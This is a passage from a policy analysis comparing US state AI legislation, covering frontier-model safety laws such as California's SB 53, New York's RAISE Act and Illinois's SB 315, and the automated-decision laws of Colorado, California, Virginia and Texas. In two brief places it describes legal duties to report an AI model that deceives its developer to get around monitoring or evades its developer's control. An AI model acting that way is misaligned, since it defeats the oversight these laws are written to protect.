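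| SB 53, signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, whistleblower protection | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | $1 million |
| RAISE as amended, March 2026, in force from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, disclosure statement filed with a state office | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
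| SB 315, signed July 2026, in force from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, whistleblower protection | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Auditor every year, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol, security against theft and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It would also have required them to take reasonable measures to prevent catastrophic harm, which amounts to a duty of care, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

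The attorney general could have acted before anyone was hurt. The penalties applied to violations that posed an imminent risk to public safety as well as those that caused death, injury or loss of property, according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A first fine was capped at 10% of computing costs. The bill covered newly trained models only if those costs exceeded $100 million, so the cap for them would have been at least $10 million. For fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a developer trains further, the computing-cost threshold was $10 million.

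California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on computing providers. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the negotiators of the European Union's AI Act never considered either measure. According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition to SB 1047.

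Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of how the model was used. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. He also wrote that California had a role to play and should not wait for a catastrophe to act.

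A sponsor trying to meet the governor's objections could have made the next bill either broader or less strict. Covering small models means regulating more companies, while the complaint about basic functions suggests that the bill already regulated too much.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies publish how they assess and reduce risks, to keep them from hiding what they knew, as tobacco companies once did. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents and letting the public report them too.

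The report summarized its approach as "trust but verify". It called outside assessment "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology. It accepted computing power as a first filter for coverage but cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small firms can develop influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done.

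### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

The version of SB 53 that the Senate first passed dealt with whistleblowers and with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Senator Wiener added the duties to publish on July 8, three weeks after the experts reported.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill. Its analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes Wiener had accepted. They included annual outside audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies. Companies would also have had to disclose their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they consider a model dangerous, and tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one. The amendments also limited the bill to companies with revenue above $100 million.

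Most of these gains disappeared within two months. Amendments on August 29 and September 5 removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold and cut the top fine. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of the risks from their own internal use of a model. The state now receives confidential summaries instead.

A less noticed change concerns the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train away its safeguards. The July text required a company to report unauthorized access to its weights. The final text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, when a warning may come too late to help. One useful exception to this focus on actual harm is that a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed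 to provoke such behavior and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

The September 5 amendments also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had questioned the higher figure at a hearing. Wiener's spokesperson, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number".

It is hard to tell who requested each change. Mebust said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer.

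Opposition fell sharply. The September analysis lists nine organizations as opponents, though some organizations had not had time to respond to the latest text. Four of the nine would have accepted the bill with further changes. The Assembly passed SB 53 57–7, and the Senate accepted the amended version 29–8.

### How far SB 53 answers the veto

SB 53 meets Newsom's demand for evidence better than it meets his other demands. Companies must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and report serious incidents, and from January 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an anonymized summary of those incidents every year. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, called this "evidence-generating policy", and it will give legislators more evidence if they want stricter rules later.

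SB 53 does not answer the objection about small models. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test of the kind the experts had warned against. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted that warning to Wiener and argued that the bill should focus on the model's risk, not the developer's size. They may have had tactical reasons, since a bill that covers more companies draws more opposition, but they had read the experts' report correctly.

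Smaller developers whose models pass 10^26 operations must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the penalty clause in the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers only large frontier developers. A company with a model above that threshold and $400 million in revenue therefore faces no fine under that clause if it fails to report an incident.

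In his veto message, Newsom called adaptability "critical", but SB 53 is less adaptable than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. SB 1047 would have given the Board of Frontier Models power to update the definitions, and the July version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass a new bill to adopt them. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

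The law also does not distinguish between models by where people use them. It addresses Newsom's complaint about applying strict standards to basic functions by dropping those standards altogether. Newsom had also written that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The consequences are fairly clear, but a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can receive one.

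SB 53 follows the experts' other recommendations only in part. It follows them closely on transparency and incident reporting. It does not require outside verification, only that companies describe how they approach the use of third parties. It protects whistleblowers but limits who is covered. Overall, SB 53 addresses the objection that SB 1047 was too burdensome much better than the objection that SB 1047 missed dangerous models.

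### Three versions of New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried it in the Senate. It borrowed heavily from SB 1047. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, the original bill required annual outside audits, with a redacted version for the public, and protected employees who reported safety risks. The fines were a share of the model's computing cost. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* also describes a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for retaliation.

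New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shows that the text the legislature passed in June had neither the audits nor the whistleblower section. The audits were therefore gone before the bill reached Hochul, although CSIS dates their removal to the signed version.

Even so, the June version was much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It required "appropriate safeguards" against catastrophic harm and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation and could inspect the safety protocol, except for the parts federal law kept secret. The fines of $10 million and $30 million equal SB 1047's percentages applied to a model costing $100 million.

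The June version also covered smaller models that developers had trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. This was probably a response to DeepSeek, whose R1 model had caused alarm in January 2025. CSIS points out that the wording would have missed an equally dangerous small model made by another technique.

Hochul signed the bill in December with a memorandum complaining of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes. The chapter amendment addressed the complaint by adopting the definitions, frameworks and transparency reports in California's SB 53. Newsom had offered SB 53 to other states as a blueprint, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s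 SB 53*. The amendment also dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the rule on distilled models and the larger fines.

The amendment made some parts of the bill stricter. It added a requirement for a public report on each new model and lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophe from 100 in the June text to 50. Hochul and the legislators also created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write rules, the kind of power California's drafters had taken away from their attorney general.

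Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement with a state office and pays a share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years. California has no such requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some of the New York provisions "a marked departure" from California's law.

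In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), Gounardes presented the signing as a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms." Six months earlier, in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), he had compared the bill's requirements to seatbelts and airbags. That comparison fits the June text fairly well, but the amended law is more like requiring carmakers to publish and follow their own safety policies.

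### How the audit requirement came back

SB 1047 would have required audits starting in 2026. After that bill failed, the first draft of the RAISE Act included the audit requirement, but it was later removed. The requirement was added to SB 53 in July 2025, partly because of a mistake.

The committee's July analysis called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed, and cited the RAISE Act's passage as a sign of how important auditing was. But the analysis links to an earlier print of the New York bill, and the print that passed did not require audits. California briefly adopted an audit requirement based partly on this mistake, though the experts' report, which favored outside verification, gave the committee a better reason.

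After California also dropped the audits from SB 53, no state law required them until Illinois's SB 315. According to LegiScan's summary, SB 315 requires audits from January 2028 and regulates the auditor's access to information and the publication of results. The start date is two years earlier than the one California had considered too demanding. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

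Illinois's audits may also help enforcement in California and New York. The three states require nearly the same safety framework, so a company will probably write one and use it everywhere. If an Illinois auditor finds that the company has not followed its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York will have useful evidence, because that is also a violation in their states.

The main limit on these audits is that the company writes the framework. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but if the developer promised only weak tests, even a good audit may only confirm that it ran them. SB 1047 was meant to solve this by having a public board set auditing standards.

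California has also considered how to create a supply of trustworthy auditors. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, the auditor registration bill that stalled in August 2025, would also have required auditors to follow rules on independence. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state approve private expert bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would have strengthened checking but weakened enforcement. Neither bill passed in 2025.

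Gounardes wants to restore outside checks in New York. A follow-up bill would have third parties verify whether large developers follow their own frameworks. It will lapse when the two-year session ends at the end of December 2026 unless it becomes law first.

### Whistleblowers, coverage and the definition of catastrophe

California's law kept whistleblower protections, New York's dropped them, and Illinois's includes them and also requires an internal reporting process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS calls their omission from New York's RAISE Act a missed opportunity, since they cost little and can give early warning.

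California's whistleblower protections are strong but cover few people. They apply to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, even when the danger they report breaks no law. If such an employee is fired and shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The employee can sue and recover legal fees.

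An engineer on another team is protected only by the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. That law now covers more reports, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. Outside contractors who test a model for dangers do not get SB 53's whistleblower protection, although they may be the first to find a problem.

The change from computing cost to revenue as the second test of coverage reduces the duties on developers with little revenue. For example, SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would have applied in full to a startup that had raised $2 billion from investors, had almost no revenue and spent $300 million training a model above 10^26 operations. All three enacted laws exempt such a startup from their heaviest duties. But without the cost test, SB 53's basic duties will apply to more models as computing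 gets cheaper.

Nobody knows exactly how many companies are covered. CSIS relied on public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The San Francisco Public Press names five companies, adding Anthropic, Google and Meta. The longer list is more plausible because developers rarely publish their computing figures, the California statute counts fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, and Anthropic treated itself as covered in its letter supporting SB 53.

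The definition of catastrophe became narrower in some ways and broader in others. SB 1047 set the damage threshold at $500 million, and the later bills raised it to $1 billion. But SB 53 also covered models that evade the control of their developer or user, and New York and Illinois adopted that addition.

Halving the casualty threshold probably added little to developers' burden. The threshold determines which risks a company must describe and manage, and does not make the company liable when 51 people die.

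Illinois chose New York's deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's. The Illinois Senate GOP's summary of the signed law, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), gives the limit as 72 hours, although CSIS gives it as 15 days.

### Michigan and Massachusetts

Michigan's HB 4668 is the stricter of two similar bills in other states. It requires outside audits and covers models that cost as little as $5 million to train if the developer spent at least $100 million on computing over the previous year. But it lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. Massachusetts's S. 2630 closely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds and deadlines and no mandatory audits.

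In June 2026, CSIS described both bills as at an early stage and thought the audits in the Michigan bill might be dropped, as California's were. Both states' two-year sessions end around the turn of the year, so any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced as a new one.

### Was safety traded away?

One view is that legislators gave up the provisions that mattered in order to get a signature. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability, the July version of SB 53 asked companies only to disclose whether they had one, and the enacted text doesn't mention it. The duties on computing clusters did not return in any later bill, and neither California nor New York kept a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. If a company has published its documents, reported its incidents and followed its own framework, none of the three laws lets the state stop a release because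 the model is too dangerous.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million punishes failures to publish, to report or to follow a framework. The law leaves other legal remedies in place, so victims could still sue for damages under ordinary law. Critics sometimes overstate the law's leniency, as when the San Francisco Public Press divides the maximum fine by 50 deaths and gets $20,000 per life.

The other view is that SB 53 set a minimum that governors would sign and other states could build on. The best argument for it is in Anthropic's letter of support, which warned that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on the safety frameworks that several already published voluntarily. SB 53 makes those commitments binding. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, which found that only three of seven leading companies reported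 substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber attacks. The law gives the other four a reason to explain why they did not, though it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

The laws that followed SB 53 lend considerable support to this second view. New York added a shorter deadline, a supervisory office and higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois added audits and restored whistleblower protection. No state had any of these rules for frontier models before 2025, and replacing SB 1047 with SB 53 removed no existing protections for Californians, because SB 1047 never became law. New York's compromise is harder to defend, because the legislature had already passed a ban on unreasonable risk when Hochul negotiated it away, although she could have vetoed the whole bill.

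Since SB 53, states have added requirements for disclosure, reporting and checking, but none has brought back a standard for how safe a model must be. The duty of care at the center of SB 1047 was therefore traded away, at least for now. CSIS similarly concludes that the bills that demanded the most of companies failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). An executive order cannot give agencies powers that no statute grants, and SB 53 grants very few. That law lets the emergency office accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's and lets the Department of Technology recommend new definitions. Binding safety standards would need authority from another law or a new bill. Newsom's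 term ends in January 2027, so most of the work will fall to his successor, who can continue the order or withdraw it.

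## Bills on automated decisions in Colorado, California and other states

Bills on automated decision systems apply to any organization that uses software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Their sponsors have had to make more concessions than sponsors of the frontier-model laws, which apply to a handful of companies. Colorado enacted the broadest of the automated-decision bills in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. California legislators have let three versions die, Virginia's governor vetoed one, and Texas passed a bill that kept little of the original.

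### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's law drew heavily on a Connecticut bill that state senator James Maroney wrote as a template for other states. Maroney and Colorado's Robert Rodriguez had already helped lead a national working group of legislators on AI. According to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, the Connecticut bill died in May 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. Rodriguez's bill passed in Colorado a day later, on the last day of the session.

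The core requirement of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was that developers and "deployers" (organizations that use a system) take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The statute defined this as unlawful differential "treatment or impact" based on traits such as age, race, sex or disability. An employer that rejects applicants because they are over 50 treats them differently. An employer whose software favors recent graduates may turn away far more people over 50 without considering anyone's age, which is a differential impact.

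The duty applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

Developers also had to tell their customers what kind of data they had trained a system on, what its limits were and how they had tested it for discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management program, write an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and check each system for discrimination annually. A company that met all its duties would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

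Developers and deployers that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. The attorney general could also demand to see their assessments, but the law exempted those documents from open-records requests.

The law also gave individuals rights. A deployer had to tell people before using AI in an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let them correct wrong data and, if technically feasible, let them appeal to a human.

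Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024. In the signing letter, Polis objected to "a complex compliance regime" for all developers and deployers, worried about the effect on the state's technology industry and asked legislators to improve the law before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Polis also pointed out that the bill regulated results regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct. Soon afterward, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser jointly promised to revise the law.

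### How Colorado replaced it

Colorado took two years to revise its AI law. SB 25-318, which would have amended it, failed in May 2025, and the special session that August only delayed the law's effective date to June 30, 2026. In October 2025 Governor Polis appointed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders, who negotiated in private for about five months. They released a proposal on March 17, 2026, and the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

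Rodriguez introduced the result, SB 26-189, on May 1, less than two weeks before the session ended. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun that everybody had both lost and won. The bill's sponsors included Mark Baisley, the Republican who had proposed a longer delay a year earlier, and Brianna Titone, who had taken her name off the August 2025 bill.

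Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals and replaces the entire 2024 law. The table compares the two.

| Part | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of AI that is a "substantial factor" in decisions in eight areas | Developers and deployers of software that "materially influences" decisions in seven areas, without legal services | Mostly narrower |
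| What they must do | Take reasonable care, manage risk, assess impact every year, publish statements, report discrimination, notify people, give reasons, correct data, allow appeals | Document systems for customers, notify people, explain the software's role, correct data, allow human review | Narrower |
| Who checks | The attorney general, who could demand risk policies and impact assessments | Nobody routinely, though companies must keep records for three years | Narrower |
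| Who enforces, with what penalty | The attorney general only, with a defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations | The attorney general only, with fines up to $20,000 per violation and usually 60 days to fix a problem first | Narrower until 2030 |
| When it starts | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Later |

The 2024 law covered a system that was a substantial factor in a decision, meaning that it assisted in the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome. For the new law to apply, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking people.

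Suppose an employer's software scores 500 job applicants. If the recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications, both laws cover the software. If the recruiter reads all 500 and insists that the scores made no difference, the old law would still have applied, because a score could have changed the result. Under the new law, the employer could argue that it owes the applicants nothing.

The new law also excludes tools that only summarize information for a human reviewer. If a chatbot condenses a job application to a paragraph and omits the reason for a two-year career gap, the applicant could be rejected as a result, and the law would not require anyone to tell them.

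The 2024 law applied only to AI and protected only Colorado residents. The new law covers almost any computation on personal data that helps make a decision about someone, so it can apply to a simple scoring formula. It also protects people in other states who apply for opportunities in Colorado.

### The rights that stayed

Colorado's 2024 law already included rights to notice, an explanation, correction and human review, and SB 26-189 weakened some of them. Several accounts nevertheless present the individual rights in SB 26-189 as additions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), for example, says SB 26-189 created enhanced notice rights.

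The old law would have required deployers to notify people directly. Under the new one, a prominent public notice or a link near the place where the transaction happens is enough. The old law would also have required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new one requires them to describe the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. They have to disclose the product's name and the kinds of data it used only if the person asks. "We declined your application, and an automated score contributed" might satisfy the new wording, though it explains very little. The attorney general must write rules on the details by January 1, 2027.

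The right to human review became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Deployers must now offer it only as far as it is "commercially reasonable", whereas the old test was technical feasibility. If a lender would need to hire three people to handle appeals, review would easily be technically feasible, but the lender might now argue that it costs too much. The old law did not specify what a human review had to involve. The new one requires a trained reviewer who can overrule the software, looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".

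The new law creates no private right of action, but people can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only if the customer used its product as intended. Contracts that make one side pay for the other's discrimination are void. For example, a company that sells a hiring tool can no longer rely on standard terms that make employers cover its legal losses in discrimination cases. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO welcomed "a path to hold developers accountable".

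### Who lost an exemption

Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, stresses that the new law has no carve-out for small businesses. The 2024 law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees that met certain conditions, but only from the risk program, the impact assessments and a public statement about their systems. The new law requires none of these from anyone, so the old exemption would have nothing to cover. Small firms already had to notify people, give reasons and hear appeals under the 2024 law.

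Banks and credit unions lost more, because the new law drops their conditional exemption. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog on financial regulation, warns that this brings many new companies under the law. That may overstate the change, since the old conditions were demanding and it is not clear how many banks would have met them. In return, lenders need not send a second notice to rejected borrowers if the one federal law already requires contains what Colorado requires. The law also no longer covers fraud prevention at all, which settles the Colorado Bankers Association's 2025 complaint about declined card payments.

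Hospitals gained the most. The old exemption for health care covered only recommendations that were not high-risk and took effect only if a provider acted on them. The new one frees hospitals, insurers and others subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from nearly all the requirements, except for decisions about their own employees. They must still give patients a general notice that they use automated decision technology, and explain decisions about financial assistance. Companies that sell insurance keep an exemption for that business if they fall under Colorado's separate law on insurers' use of algorithms.

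In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objects that many industries likely to use automated decision systems are exempt. This doesn't contradict Consumer Finance Monitor's account, which was about banks.

### Enforcement and the fight over the rules

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, as was the case with the 2024 law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. The larger change is that a company can now avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within 60 days after the attorney general finds it. Under the 2024 law, a company had a defense only if it found the violation itself and was following a recognized risk framework. The attorney general can deny the 60 days if the violation was deliberate or repeated, or if it can't be fixed.

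The Colorado AFL-CIO and other groups asked the sponsors to remove the 60-day period for fixing violations, but it stayed in. It expires at the end of 2029. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many companies got the chance to fix a violation and how many did, so legislators will have figures if someone proposes extending the provision.

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would take 40 percent of one employee's time.

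Weiser published draft rules on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Weiser's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. The Chamber also wants to narrow a rule on when to presume that software has materially influenced a decision, which continues the 2024 dispute over the term "substantial factor" in the statute. EPIC and two consumer groups urged stronger rules at the hearing.

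Enforcement may not begin on January 1. An order in xAI's lawsuit barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 law or any replacement passed in that session until shortly after the court rules on the company's request to block it. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

### California's three attempts

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pursued a similar law in California since 2023. Her first bill, AB 331, would have made developers and deployers of automated decision tools assess their impact every year and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department. Deployers would have had to notify people and, where technically feasible, let them ask for a decision made another way. The bill would also have let people sue over discrimination. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2023,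 which killed it.

AB 2930, introduced in 2024, kept the impact assessments but left enforcement to public officials. It passed the Assembly, but late amendments in the Senate limited it to employment, removing housing, lending, health care and most of its other subjects. Bauer-Kahan let it die without a floor vote at the end of August.

AB 1018 restored the wider coverage in 2025. It passed the Assembly 50–16 and two Senate committees by 11–2 and 5–2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). CalMatters (2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan held the bill over in September to allow more time for talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents. One early tracker report incorrectly said that Newsom had vetoed it.

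AB 1018 stayed on the Senate's inactive file for eleven months. It came back on August 21, 2026, ten days before the deadline for passing bills. The Senate amended it that day and again on August 28. California prints each amended bill with deletions struck through and additions in italics, so the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) shows what changed that week.

| Subject | Text of August 21 | Text of August 28 |
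|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | A written disclosure in plain language | A "clear and conspicuous notice", with instructions for getting more information |
| Whether the deployer is using the system as its developer intended | In the disclosure | Deleted |
| The person's rights and the deadline for using them | In the disclosure | Deleted from this notice |
| Which personal traits the system measures | In the disclosure | On request |
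| Whom to contact | In the disclosure | On request |
| Notice after an adverse decision | The traits measured, the sources of the data and the factors that weighed most | A description of the decision and the system's role, with the rest on request |
| Labor Commissioner | Defined | Definition deleted |
| Updates to a system | Not mentioned in the developer's duties | Developers must tell deployers about substantial changes |

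Most of these edits require more effort from the person affected, and only the one in the last row clearly helps them. Someone turned down for an apartment could still have learned which factors weighed most, but only by asking. The edits also deleted the definition of the Labor Commissioner, the official who handles complaints about employers, which suggests that the commissioner lost a role in enforcing the bill.

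The biggest cut was made before the August 28 print, probably on August 21, so the print does not mark it. In 2025 the bill required developers to test their systems for discrimination and, from 2030, to submit to outside audits. In the August 28 text, the section on developers covers only record-keeping and documents for customers, and the official digest mentions neither tests nor audits. The text still defines "disparate impact" and "disparate treatment", as earlier versions did. GovBuddy's summary still describes impact assessments, so a reader who relied on it would think the bill much stronger than it was.

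Much of the new wording in the California bill comes from Colorado's SB 26-189. Its definition of an adverse outcome and its new definition of a consequential decision match Colorado's almost word for word, as do the provisions on "clear and conspicuous notice" and a "simple-to-follow process" for requesting information. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO told legislators in May that SB 26-189 should not be "a model for other states", but the California bill adopted its wording three months later.

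The drafters seem to have hurried. An exemption for lenders under federal financial privacy law refers to a paragraph that no longer deals with financial services, and another clause cites the wrong letters for two definitions.

The last action FastDemocracy lists for AB 1018 is from August 30, when the Senate put the bill in line for a final vote. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that it failed to pass by the deadline and "is now dead". The association opposed the bill, but its account fits the official history, which shows no vote. The tracker still lists the association as an opponent, although hospitals won an exemption on August 21, as they had in Colorado. Because the two-year session is over, a fourth attempt would need a new bill. SB 947, a narrower California measure on workplace decisions, has a separate history.

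### Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Connecticut, where the template came from, has not passed it. A slimmed-down version of Maroney's SB 2 passed the Senate on a party-line vote in 2024, but Lamont's veto threat stopped it in the House. A narrower SB 2 passed the Senate 32–4 in 2025 and also died in the House. In 2026 the CART Act became law, and its first obligations began on October 1. Mills reports that employers giving official notice of mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI was involved. This tells workers something about why they lost their jobs, but it does not require employers to prevent discrimination in hiring.

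Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, in February 2025. Like Colorado's 2024 law, it required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with impact assessments and notices. It was milder in some ways, covering only AI that its developer specifically intended to make important decisions or be a substantial factor in them, and capping most fines at $1,000 per violation. Governor Glenn Youngkin still vetoed it that March, arguing that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would burden startups and drive away investment.

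In Texas, the bill changed before any vote. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709 in December 2024, which required reasonable care and impact assessments, much like Colorado's law. Three months later he filed HB 149 in its place, and it became law in June 2025. HB 149 bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it states that a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. Software that rejects people over 50 far more often than younger people is therefore legal under this law unless someone can show that the company intended to discriminate. HB 149 has higher fines than Colorado's law, up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. It took effect in January 2026, a year before Colorado's replacement.

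### Why these bills shrank

The number of industries involved is probably the main reason. SB 53 covered only a few AI developers, so most businesses had no reason to care, and it ended with nine listed opponents. AB 1018 had more than 70. Critics of Colorado's 2024 law ranged from technology companies to school districts, according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026). Each industry can argue that it already has a regulator and ask for an exemption, so sponsors either narrow the bill or keep the opponents. Exemptions helped produce a near-unanimous vote in Colorado, but California's exemption for hospitals came too late or was too limited.

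This breadth leads to disputes over definitions. A frontier developer knows whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but an employer may not know whether its scheduling software "materially influences" who gets promoted. The uncertainty matters more when the duties are heavy, because a company that guesses wrong may skip a required assessment. When the main duty is to post a notice, a cautious company can post one everywhere. This may be why Colorado's business groups accepted a definition that is still open to argument once the assessment requirement was removed.

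Companies said from the start that compliance would cost too much. In 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Polis to consider small businesses, which feared lawsuits and the expense of following different rules in each state. The evidence on cost is thin. In October 2026 the Chamber complained that Colorado had published no estimate of what its new, lighter rules would cost. Alston & Bird expects that companies may well keep assessing their AI systems without a legal requirement, so some presumably find it worthwhile.

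Rodriguez blamed the money companies had spent on the issue, telling a Senate committee that with it "we could have probably built a wing here at the Capitol", News From The States reported. *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that he also told Colorado Public Radio he had "whittled this bill down" and was not happy about it. The IAPP attributes some of the change to a shift among governments, many of which wanted firm AI safety rules in 2024 but now worry more about holding the technology back.

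The federal government has openly opposed rules on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order in December 2025 singled out Colorado's law as burdensome, and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit with an argument under the Equal Protection Clause. The 2024 text was open to that argument because it counted unequal impact as discrimination and exempted software used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". SB 26-189 does not contain the phrase "algorithmic discrimination", and EPIC notes that this may leave xAI with little to challenge.

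But the timing limits how much federal pressure can explain. The lawsuit did not shape the working group's proposal, which was published in March 2026, before xAI sued in April, and which the legislature adopted almost unchanged. The executive order came while the group was meeting and could have influenced it. Neither explains the failure of AB 331, AB 2930 and Connecticut's first SB 2, or Polis's reservations, all of which came before the current administration took office. Federal hostility probably sped up a retreat that state politics had already started.

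### Rights for individuals or duties to test

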